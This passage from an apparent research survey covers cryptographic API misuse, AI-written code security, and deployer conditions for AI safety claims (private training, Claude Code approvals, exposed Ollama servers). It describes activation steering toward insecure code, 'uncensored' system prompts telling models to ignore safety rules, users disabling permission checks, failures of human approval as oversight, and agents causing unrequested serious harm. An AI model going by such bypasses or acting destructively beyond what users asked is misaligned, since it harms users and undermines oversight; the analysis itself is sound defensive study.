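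Lu and colleagues then added an instruction that included the sentence "You must always produce secure, modern code using the standard APIs." In other runs, they searched a collection of reference material and gave the model the five most relevant passages. The table shows the share of valid programs with misuse:

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
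| A general instruction to be secure | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Library documentation | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Secure code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of known mistakes | 0% | 29.5% |

The general instruction reduced GPT-5.5's rate by 18.9 percentage points but Llama's by only 5.2. Given descriptions of mistakes, each with a rule for avoiding it, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs, none of which had any of the 13 kinds of misuse. The descriptions covered the same 13 kinds that the researchers checked for, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a specific rule, but not that it would avoid a mistake missing from the list.

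The code examples helped both models more than documentation did. They also helped Llama write working programs. With examples, 97.5% of its programs were valid, compared with 85.3% with library documentation and 79.9% with developer guides. Acar's participants likewise completed more tasks with Stack Overflow than with official documentation. But Lu's team had first screened its examples for misuse, so copying them was safe.

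The test probably understates what GPT-5.5 can do. Lu and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning and allowed one attempt per program, without letting it compile or review the result. The programs were also short and self-contained, unlike most commercial software.

### Rust and Python

Two other studies from 2026 report alarming rates, but both count many problems that are minor or have little to do with misuse.

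*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested programs that three older models, including GPT-4o, wrote to encrypt with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled, and 32 of these (57%) had a flaw. All 32 would crash if decryption failed, so an attacker might be able to shut down a server by sending it a damaged message, but this wouldn't expose any data. Only two of the 56 programs had a critical flaw. One repeated a nonce, and the other had a key written into the code.

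Some prompts first asked the model to explain what AES-GCM requires and how to generate nonces safely. Only 6.7% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 35% for a plain request. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the models invented functions that don't exist because they had explained the principles first. But the researchers' own security prompt recommends one of these functions, `generate_nonce`, and one of the successful programs uses it. Some of the models may instead have called a real function incorrectly.

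*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python tasks, each with three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one encouraged a bad practice (such as turning off certificate checks "for compatibility"), and one spelled out good practice and forbade known mistakes. Depending on the model, 56% to 89% of the programs had at least one flaw. Averaged over the models, the rate was 76.9% with the bad-practice prompt, 74.2% with the neutral prompt and 71.7% with the secure prompt. The models often avoided the mistake that the secure prompt mentioned but made others.

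These rates are hard to compare with Lu's because the CIPHER test covers 58 kinds of flaw instead of 13, including minor ones such as keeping a password in memory for too long. GPT-4o decided which programs were faulty, and its verdicts were about 86% accurate when Manolov and colleagues checked a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of flaws and a small model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the lowest, perhaps because the stronger model wrote longer programs with more places for flaws to be found. GPT-5.1 Codex had a higher rate when asked for security (73.7%) than when given bad advice (65.3%). The test is therefore evidence that explicit security requirements in a prompt don't reliably prevent flaws, but weaker evidence of how many AI-written programs an attacker could exploit.

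None of these experiments compares AI-written code with what the same developers would have written themselves. Manolov and colleagues cite a 2023 user study suggesting that people with AI assistants can produce less secure code and be overconfident in it.

### Steering a model from the inside

Prompts aren't the only way to influence a model. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, changed the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their method, CrypSteer, works as follows:

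1. Take two versions of a program that differ in one cryptographic choice, such as SHA-256 in one and SHA-1 in the other.
2. Run both through the model, average the activations at one layer over each program, and subtract the insecure average from the secure one.
3. Repeat this for thousands of programs in four programming languages, covering ten kinds of misuse.
4. Scale all the differences to the same length and find a direction v that most of them share.
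5. When the model writes a new program, add a multiple of v to its activations at every step.

If h is the original activation, the new one is

h′ = h + α·σ·v

Here σ measures how much activations normally vary, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model towards insecure choices. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Strength α | Secure choice | Valid program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
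| −1 | 33% | 54% | 18% |
| 0 (no steering) | 62% | 73% | 48% |
| 1 | 77% | 70% | 57% |

Across the five models, steering increased the share of secure choices by 5.3 to 15 percentage points. The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by less, 2.3 to 9.7 points, mainly because steering made some programs invalid. Doubling the steering strength reduced this second share in four of the five models.

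CrypSteer also increased secure choices by 3.9 to 13.2 points on kinds of misuse that the researchers had left out when calculating the direction. The experiment with GPT-5.5 and the list of mistakes didn't test this. But steering requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial AI services don't have. The researchers also tried it only on fairly small open models. As the first row of the table shows, somebody could also use steering to make a model write worse code.

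### Agents that check their own work

Many developers now use coding agents, which can compile a program, run tests and revise the code. A compiler would catch most of the failures in the Rust experiment, but an agent may not notice misuse by running its code, because code that misuses a primitive usually passes ordinary tests.

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) tested agents on replacing a program's cryptographic algorithms with ones designed to resist quantum computers. Some of the agents could call an independent checker, which found errors that the agents' own round-trip tests had missed. But access to the checker did not increase the share of tasks completed in any of four comparisons.

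In one failed attempt, the agent mixed up the two outputs of the key generation function and treated a public key as a private one. The checker reported that key generation had failed. The agent rewrote the code twice without fixing the mistake, and the final program compiled but couldn't generate its keys.

The agents were free to ignore the checker, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if their code had to pass it before they could finish. Lu, Spero and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which coding assistants check every program for misuse and, if a program fails, warn the user, repair the code or start again.

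### Finding misuse in existing code

Language models can also look for mistakes in existing code. *CryptoScope* (2025) describes a system that gives a model relevant cryptographic knowledge and has it reason through a program step by step, without running it. The system found nine previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source projects. Claude Mythos Preview later found the wolfSSL nonce flaw in a similar way.

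These discoveries show that models can find real flaws, but they don't show how many false alarms the models also raised. If there are many, developers may stop paying attention to the warnings. Andersson and Monperrus cite a comparison of six static analysers for Java, which found that developers often reject the tools' warnings because too many are wrong.

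## Whether the fault lies with developers or with the design

Much of the insecure code on Stack Overflow and from AI assistants misuses the same few library functions. Some security experts blame the developers who call these functions, while others blame the designers of the functions or of the underlying cryptographic schemes, or the employers who never asked for security.

### Four explanations

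According to Waters (2005) in *Want Better Security?*, the software security expert Gary McGraw was famous for telling developers to take responsibility for security, but had by then begun to spread the blame more widely. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019), in *Usability Smells*, offer some evidence that developers ignore the help they already have. They read 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries and judged 2,317 relevant. In 195 of these, the developer asked something that the library's own resources already answered, and in another 93 the developer lacked basic knowledge of cryptography. These make up only about one in eight of the relevant questions, and Patnaik and colleagues attribute the rest to problems with the libraries, such as missing documentation or difficult installation. The Android developers who switched off certificate checks are a stronger case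 for blaming developers, because the standard check would nearly always have worked.

Green and Smith, in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, blame library interfaces. They complain that library designers treat developers as experts who "should know better", although a typical software engineer can't be expected to know cryptography's many pitfalls. The best evidence for this comes from the studies by Nadi's and Acar's groups, described below.

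Joux blamed the scheme when he criticised GCM for relying too heavily on unique nonces, and Bernstein took the same view when he wrote of "error-prone cryptographic designs". Designers have since removed some dangerous conditions of use with few drawbacks, which supports this view. An ECDSA signer can calculate the secret number for each signature instead of drawing it at random, and Sony might have kept its key secret if the standard had always required this.

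*Security Is a Human Problem* (2024) puts more weight on employers. It argues that developers do care about security but work under time pressure for organisations that reward new features. The Bonn password experiments support this, since no student provided secure storage without being asked.

### What Java developers find hard

In 2016, Nadi, Krüger and colleagues, in *Jumping Through Hoops*, combined four small studies of developers who use cryptography in Java. They read 100 of the most viewed questions on Stack Overflow, examined 100 open-source projects, and surveyed 11 people who had asked such questions and 37 other developers. Seven of the questions turned out to be off topic. The others showed these obstacles:

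| Obstacle | Questions |
|---|---|
| Using the interface, for instance calling functions in the right order | 53 |
| Not knowing enough cryptography | 14 |
| Setting up the software | 14 |
| Finding a suitable library | 6 |
| Both the interface and a lack of knowledge | 6 |

One developer called a function that encrypts part of a message but ignored the encrypted bytes it returned, so decryption failed. Three others confused encryption with hashing, including one who wanted to decrypt a SHA-256 hash.

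In the larger survey, 24 of the 37 developers (65%) found their usual library hard to use. Knowing more cryptography doesn't seem to have helped. The library was hard for 3 of the 5 who called themselves somewhat knowledgeable, 12 of the 18 who said knowledgeable, and 9 of the 14 who said very knowledgeable. Many never had trouble choosing between, for example, encryption and hashing, but 35% frequently struggled to find the right sequence of calls. One developer wrote that cryptographic libraries "should be reserved to people who implement protocols" and that ordinary developers need something much simpler.

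This is good evidence that the interfaces are difficult, but Nadi and colleagues didn't measure whether difficulty leads to insecure code. A developer can struggle with a function and still use it correctly, or find an unsafe one easy to use. Sorting the questions was also fairly subjective. The two researchers who did it had an agreement score of 0.41 for the obstacles, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

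### Five Python libraries compared

Acar, Backes and colleagues measured security directly in a 2017 experiment, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed about 52,000 Python programmers who had contributed to GitHub projects. Of these, 1,571 agreed to take part and 256 finished with valid answers. About three quarters of the 256 programmed as part of their main job, and about the same share had no security background.

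The researchers asked participants to imagine writing an app for volunteers who document pollution or child labour in dangerous places and whose devices might be seized, so everyone knew that security mattered. They assigned each participant one of five libraries, largely at random. One group created an encryption key, stored it in a password-protected file, and encrypted and decrypted a text with it. The other group did similar tasks with public and private keys and also had to validate a certificate.

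The table shows the results for the first group. Odds are successes per failure, given relative to PyCrypto, the most popular library. An asterisk marks a difference from PyCrypto that could easily be due to chance.

| Library | Designed for ease of use | Share of volunteers who got through the tasks | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 35% | 1 | 1 |
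| M2Crypto | No | 23% | 0.26 | 2.2* |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 35% | 1.7* | 19 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 19% | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 25% | 1.6* | 11 |

The simpler libraries led to much more secure code. In the encryption task, Acar and colleagues counted 17 weak ciphers, 23 weak modes and 29 constant IVs among PyCrypto users. They counted none among users of the three simpler libraries, mostly because those libraries made the choices themselves. (The count may flatter PyNaCl, whose users had to supply a nonce. The marking scheme for this task doesn't seem to have covered it.)

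For key storage, PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, and 17 solutions used a homemade method instead, often a simple hash. The library cryptography.io did have such a function, but ten solutions gave it a constant salt, even though the example in the documentation correctly used a random one. The example did not explain why the salt was random.

Keyczar had the best security record and was the hardest to use. It had no public function for creating a key from within a program, and its documentation was an 11-page report with a few shortened examples. Its users produced only 16 working solutions to the shared-key tasks, 12 of which were secure. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A developer with a real deadline would probably switch to a library like PyCrypto.

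Cryptography.io had a similar gap on the public-key tasks. The library has a simple layer called "recipes" and a lower-level one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. These tasks mostly required hazmat, and the odds of secure code were only about 1.5 times PyCrypto's, instead of 19 times. Validating a certificate was the hardest task with any library. Only 22% of participants produced working code for it, and none of that code was secure.

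Participants were assigned libraries largely at random, so their diligence can't easily explain such large differences. However, more people gave up on some libraries than on others, so those who persisted with Keyczar may have been unusually capable. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of a library's interface from that of its documentation. Years of Python experience made no detectable difference to security. Across all the libraries, about one in five working solutions were insecure even though the participants who wrote them believed they were secure.

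### Green and Smith's ten principles

Green and Smith proposed ten principles for security interfaces, building on general advice that the software engineer Joshua Bloch published in 2006, according to *Don't forget your classics* (2021). The wording below follows the summary in *Usable Crypto APIs*, from the German university H-BRS. The examples are not Green and Smith's.

| Principle | Example | Followed? |
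|---|---|---|
| Build cryptography into standard functions, so that most developers never deal with it | Android's standard connections check certificates automatically | Yes |
| Make the interface powerful enough for security and other needs | PyNaCl couldn't turn a password into a key | No |
| Make it easy to learn without cryptographic expertise | Java developers have to understand names like "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding" | No |
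| Fit the way developers already work | In cURL's name check, "true" silently became 1 | No |
| Make it easy to use without documentation | A Java TLS function skips the name check unless the caller fills in a certain field | No |
| Make it hard to misuse, and make errors visible | In TLS 1.3, a constant nonce breaks the connection | Yes |
| Choose safe, unambiguous defaults | Java uses ECB if the developer names no mode | No |
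| Provide a testing mode | Android has separate settings for test versions | Yes |
| Make code easy to read, maintain and update | argon2-cffi lets developers load recommended settings by name | Yes |
| Help developers communicate with end users | Android had no ready-made certificate warning | No |

Some of the principles conflict with each other. A more powerful interface usually gives developers more ways to make mistakes, and a testing mode is dangerous if they forget to turn it off. Patnaik and colleagues matched most of the library problems in their sample to at least one principle, but found that no principle clearly covered slow performance.

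### Encrypting a file

In slightly simplified Java, the shortest way to encrypt a file is:

```
c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
out = c.doFinal(file);
```

This runs without an error, and the result decrypts correctly. But the developer named no mode, so Java uses ECB, which reveals repeated blocks, as in Adobe's password file, and doesn't detect tampering. A safe version with AES-GCM is longer:

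```
iv = new byte[12];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(iv);
c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new GCMParameterSpec(128, iv));
out = c.doFinal(file);
```

The developer has to know that the IV must be new for each encryption, that 128 is the length of the authentication tag in bits, and that decryption needs the same IV. Sample code on Mintlify, a documentation site, has a comment about putting the IV in front of the ciphertext, but the function returns only the ciphertext.

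PyNaCl is a Python interface to libsodium, a library designed to be easy to use. With PyNaCl the same job takes one line, `SecretBox(key).encrypt(file, nonce)`. In the simple layer of cryptography.io it is `Fernet(key).encrypt(file)`. The table shows who makes each decision, using the versions of the Python libraries that Acar and colleagues tested:

| Decision | Java | PyNaCl (libsodium) | cryptography.io, simple layer |
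|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Developer | Library | Library |
| Mode | Developer, or ECB by default | Library | Library |
| IV or nonce | Developer | Developer | Library |
| Tag length | Developer, with GCM | Library | Library |
| How to store the key | Developer | Developer | Developer |

None of the three stops a developer from writing the key into the program.

Java's maintainers have responded to the risk from defaults mainly with advice. OpenJDK's *Add note to Cipher javadoc about using full transformation* proposed adding a recommendation to the function's documentation that developers always name the cipher, mode and padding. Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation* still lists ECB as the default mode for many ciphers.

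Changing the default would be difficult because programs that rely on it could no longer decrypt their old files. Switching to AES-GCM would also require an IV, which those programs don't store. Even a small accidental change in one update broke requests that left the mode or padding blank, as OpenJDK's *Empty mode/padding in cipher transformations* describes. The repair then made Java too lenient, and it accepted malformed requests such as "AES//". *Stricter checking for cipher transformations* (Mesde, 2026) describes a further correction, but plain "AES" remains a valid request.

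Java 26 came out on 17 March 2026, according to Inside Java's *JDK 26 Security Enhancements* (2026), and has a new setting for disabling chosen algorithms. BellSoft's *Liberica JDK 26+37* notes that it disables nothing by default, though this may change. The setting matches requests by their exact text, as OpenJDK's *Restrict algorithms at JCE layer* explains. An administrator who blocks "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding" may still be allowing "AES", which does the same thing.

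### How well the explanations hold up

Individual carelessness can't be the main explanation for misuse. Sony, Samsung, Amazon and PayPal all made basic mistakes, as did manufacturers in several countries and wolfSSL, whose business is cryptography. Wurster and van Oorschot (2008) argue in *The Developer is the Enemy* that developers ignore security tools to meet deadlines and can't be relied on to choose the safer option. But they consider it unrealistic to train every developer in security, and want experts to concentrate on the much smaller number of widely used libraries.

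Better interfaces can't prevent all misuse either, because developers also disable protections that work. Amazon and PayPal overrode a safe default in cURL, and thousands of Android developers replaced a working certificate check. Some developers have better reasons for bypassing a protection. Wurster and van Oorschot describe a feature of the programming language PHP that automatically neutralised dangerous characters in data from users. It acted before anyone knew how the program would use the data, so it often made the wrong changes, and the design left many developers little choice but to write code to undo them.

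Removing a choice from an interface works best when no developer needs that choice. CryptoLint found many Android apps that seeded the secure random number generator with a constant. HackerNoon's *Implementing LICMA Python and Java Analysis Components for Crypto Misuse Detection* reports that the interface design of five Python libraries makes this mistake impossible.

Safe choices also go out of date. Acar and colleagues accepted 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2 as enough, a sixtieth of the number recommended today for storing passwords. A library that makes such choices for developers protects them only while somebody maintains it, and Keyczar, one such library, has since been deprecated.

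Designers of primitives can do even less about some conditions of use. Misuse-resistant encryption tolerates a repeated nonce but not a key that anyone can read in the program. Such keys and faulty certificate checks made up nearly half of the flaws that Lazar's group found in applications that used cryptography, and a better cipher would not have prevented any of them.

The Bonn experiments showed that employers could achieve a lot simply by asking for security. But most of the freelancers still fell short of good practice when the researchers asked for secure storage. Acar's participants also had a reason to write secure code, since they knew that lives might depend on it. Asking for security makes developers try, but they still need an interface they can use correctly.

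### Causes and responsibility

Experiments can measure how much a safer default, a clearer example or an explicit request for security reduces misuse. They can't assign each cause a percentage of the blame, because the causes interact. In the first Bonn study, Spring's ready-made password function helped students who had been asked for security but didn't help those who hadn't.

Responsibility depends on factors such as what each party knew, what it could reasonably have done and what it had promised. In *Developers Are Neither Enemies Nor Users*, Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues (2021) reviewed 72 studies and concluded that many interfaces and tools rest on false beliefs, such as that developers are security experts or that security is everyone's priority. They call it "rational and legitimate" for developers to consider revenue. Somebody whose data leaked because an app's developer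 wanted more advertising income might disagree, and no experiment could settle the dispute.

Wurster and van Oorschot call developers the enemy and Green and Smith insist that they are not, but both pairs recommend the same remedy, safer interfaces. The experiments support that remedy, at least for choices that a library can make on the developer's behalf. A developer who asks Java for plain "AES" today is still ignoring Oracle's written advice. Java's maintainers have kept a default whose dangers were clear by 2013, understandably, because changing it would break existing programs. Either the developer or the maintainers could prevent the next file from being encrypted in ECB mode, so neither is excused by the other's failure to do so.

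## AI safety properties that depend on how the deployer uses the model

Many AI safety claims also come with conditions of use. A company may test a model with a content filter switched on, or with a person approving every action. The results may not hold if a deployer (a person or organisation that puts somebody else's model into use) leaves these out. Hardly any of these claims come with a proof. One exception is a privacy guarantee, but many developers who claim it break one of its conditions.

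### Private training on shuffled data

A trained model can give away whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

Pr[result in E, training on D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in E, training on D′] + δ

The privacy loss ε should be small, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in a million. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Like the definition of secure encryption, this guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell two situations apart.

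The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It divides the training data into batches and processes each batch in three steps:

1. For each record, compute the change that would make the model fit that record better.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record has much influence.
3. Add the changes together, add random noise, and update the model with the result.

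The privacy comes partly from the noise and partly from the attacker not knowing which batches contained a given record. The standard proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides at random, separately for every record and every batch, whether to include the record. Poisson sampling is slow for a dataset too large to fit in memory, and it produces batches of different sizes, which AI hardware handles badly. Most programs therefore shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches.

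*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) traces the mismatch between how DP-SGD is analyzed and how it is run to the 2016 paper that introduced it. That paper said that programs shuffle the data in practice, but assumed random sampling "for ease of analysis".

For example, suppose a program shuffles 12 records into four batches of three, and each record contributes a single number. The attacker knows that 11 of the records contribute −1 and wants to know whether the twelfth contributes +1 or is a blank that contributes 0. Three batches each add up to −3. The remaining batch adds up to −1 if the record is there and −2 if it is blank, so it stands out either way. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, so a total of −2 could come from two ordinary records. Noise blurs the totals under both methods, but with shuffling the attacker knows what an ordinary total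 should be.

Chua and colleagues used a construction of this kind to calculate how far the usual proof can be wrong. In the table, σ is the amount of noise as a multiple of the largest contribution one record can make. There are 10,000 batches, and δ is one in a million:

| Noise σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

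Leaving δ aside, under the guarantee in the first row, an attacker who starts out thinking a record is equally likely to be in the data or not can never become more than 88% sure. The best guarantee that could be true with shuffling allows 99.998%. Going through the data in a fixed order would have been almost exactly as bad.

This is misuse in the same sense as reusing a nonce. The proof is correct, the code that adds the noise can be correct, and training runs normally even when the condition is broken. However, whoever trains the model is usually the one who breaks the condition, and deployers receive a privacy figure they can't easily check.

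### How much shuffled training leaks

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the leak by simulating an attack. In each round, a program trains a model either with a chosen record or with a blank in its place, and the attacker guesses which. Suppose the attacker reports the record as present in 80% of the rounds that include it and 1% of the rounds that don't. The record makes that report 80 times as likely, so ε must be at least ln 80, or about 4.4, and a developer who had claimed an ε of 3 would be wrong.

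They tried 101 combinations of settings taken from two published projects, one on images and one on language, and found a substantial gap in two thirds of them. These were the largest gaps for each dataset:

| Training data | ε by the usual proof | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photos of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
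| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The image team had stated that it shuffled its data but reported the figure for Poisson sampling. The language team hadn't mentioned shuffling, but its code shuffled the data using the standard data loader of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. As with ECB in Java, a developer could break the condition by accepting what the library provided.

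The figures in the table are for an extremely powerful attacker, who controls every other record's contribution and sees every update. To save computing time, Annamalai and colleagues measured them on a simplified version of DP-SGD, which they treat as equivalent for an attacker this strong. They also trained real models against an attacker who could plant one contribution in each batch. With a claimed ε of 1, they measured 3.46 for batches of 100 records but 0.96 for batches of 1,000. When the attacker could plant only the target record, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed one.

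This isn't evidence that anyone's data leaked. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker, so developers who want protection only against weak attackers shouldn't claim differential privacy.

Instead of shuffling the data, some programs may split it into batches first and then shuffle the batches, which is worse. Annamalai and colleagues found this in 290 files of public code for ordinary, non-private training, or 2.6% of the files they compared. In private training, this mistake raised the measured ε to 1.00 when the claimed value was 0.1.

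Designers have responded in two ways. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses massively parallel computing to make Poisson sampling practical for large datasets. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) instead puts each record into one randomly chosen batch, independently of the others, so the other records' positions no longer reveal where it is. This method runs much like shuffling, and in practical settings its privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

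Many developers still shuffle their data instead of using Poisson sampling. In January 2026, *DP-λCGD* called it "common but undesirable" to shuffle but report the privacy figure for Poisson sampling. In August, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* noted that many large-scale programs use shuffling because it is faster.

### Conditions without a proof

Most other AI safety claims rest on tests, and their conditions are instructions in ordinary language. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked for approval before doing either. Users who tired of this could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. They could also turn off all approval requests with the option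 `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic calls "unsafe in most situations".

Companies that release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't build in prompts like these, because deployers run the model on their own machines with their own software. They can only offer advice and tools. When Reuters asked about misuse of such models, Meta pointed to its protection tools for developers and its responsible use guide, according to Carrier Management (2026). A deployer can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). This changes the weights that the company tested, so the deployer has to test the model again.

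Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take measures to ensure that they use the systems according to their instructions, and to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

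Stand-alone systems on the market by the new date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty to follow the instructions also won't apply to most people who use a coding agent or run a chat model at home, because these tools aren't normally high-risk systems.

### Exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach the model, but changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days looking for Ollama servers open to the internet, working with Censys, a company that scans the internet. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS report, states that they found 175,108 in 130 countries.

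The total overstates how many servers were reachable at any one time. Of the servers counted, 36% appeared in the scan only once, while about 23,000 that stayed online produced most of the activity. A reachable server also wasn't necessarily misused or exposed by mistake, since some owners may have wanted to share theirs. But nearly half of the servers offered models that could call tools, for instance to run code or use other software. A stranger who reaches one of these may be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense.

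At least 201 servers, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt, standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true share is certainly higher, because the researchers could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of the prompts they could read might enable harmful activity, a much broader category than "uncensored" prompts. A search of prompts would also miss deployers who had removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

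Later figures suggest exposure is growing. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. This count covers many kinds of software, so it can't be compared with the earlier count of 175,108. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, a tool that connects AI models to other services and stores the passwords for them. Of the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% had at least one critical flaw. These flaws are bugs rather than misuse, but a deployer who neither restricts access nor installs updates is exposed to both.

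### Approving without reading

Claude Code's requests for permission are a safeguard that depends on users' attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval turned off. At some point, 62% of users have either turned approval off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

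Users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are for harmless commands, so users could be reading them and still approve nearly all. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, so they seem to read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and missed only six that testers had refused.

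Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Every tester who approved the command had followed the procedure. Software can't make users read a command before approving it, so a safety claim that depends on "human approval" can fail even when every deployer complies.

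On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The check also sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run anything.

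Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This again relies on their attention, but for far fewer decisions.

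### What carries over from cryptography

Cryptographic designers have had the most success with conditions that the system meets by itself, as TLS 1.3 does by computing every nonce. The automatic check in Claude Code and the new sampling method for private training likewise replace something people had to remember with something the software does every time.

Designers can also limit the damage from a broken condition. Misuse-resistant encryption does this for repeated nonces. Sandboxing a coding agent does it for careless approvals, because an approved command can damage only what is inside the sandbox. If a deployer removes a chat model's safety instructions, the model can write harmful text, but without tools it can't act on that text. Sandboxing and withholding tools clearly reduce the damage, but nobody can calculate by how much, whereas cryptographers can do so for misuse-resistant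 encryption.

Field measurement should also carry over from cryptography to AI. The Ollama scan and Anthropic's usage data are the AI counterparts of the internet scans for repeated nonces. AI companies that state a condition of use could also report how often users meet it, but only for software that sends data back to them. For models on private machines, an outside scan may be the best available measurement.

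### Where the comparison fails

Nonce reuse and the harm it causes are easy to define. Differential privacy is defined just as precisely, so Annamalai and colleagues could show that particular figures were wrong. "Harmful" and "safe" have no such definition. Anthropic had to decide which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and it had a model grade harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. Other people could reasonably have made these judgments differently.

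The conditions are also partly unknown. Developers use alignment training to make models behave as intended. Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic into how models work internally, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey adds that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. A deployer who uses a model in an unfamiliar setting may therefore break a condition that nobody has written down.

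Cryptographers have missed conditions too. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi exploited a step that no proof had covered. Once they knew about it, they could state the missing rule simply, as "install each key only once", and the rule stayed true. An AI model's conditions, however, can change with the next version. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Upgrading could therefore weaken the protection a deployer gets from reading a model's reasoning.

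Deployers' motives can also differ. The Android developers who turned off certificate checks wanted their apps to work and didn't want to expose their users. Someone who installs an "uncensored" prompt wants the safety rules gone, so clearer documentation and safer defaults won't help. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it releases the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and SentinelLABS points out that the company will never see many of the systems that use them.

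### The case for deployer freedom

Some people remove restrictions for good reasons. A novelist may want a violent scene, and a security team may need a realistic phishing email to train its staff. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some use of the exposed servers is legitimate and some "obviously criminal". SentinelLABS also says that open weights allow research and flexibility that hosted services can't match. For instance, a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company.

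This argument is strongest when the deployer bears the risk. A developer who turns off approval on a spare laptop mostly endangers their own files, but an unprotected server that strangers can use to send spam harms other people. The argument also doesn't free model makers from responsibility. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that these companies can't answer for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and provide guidance and tools to reduce it.

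Restricting developers too tightly can also lead them to bypass safeguards. Android developers had less need to accept every certificate once they had a separate setting for test versions. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automatic check for coding agents because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.
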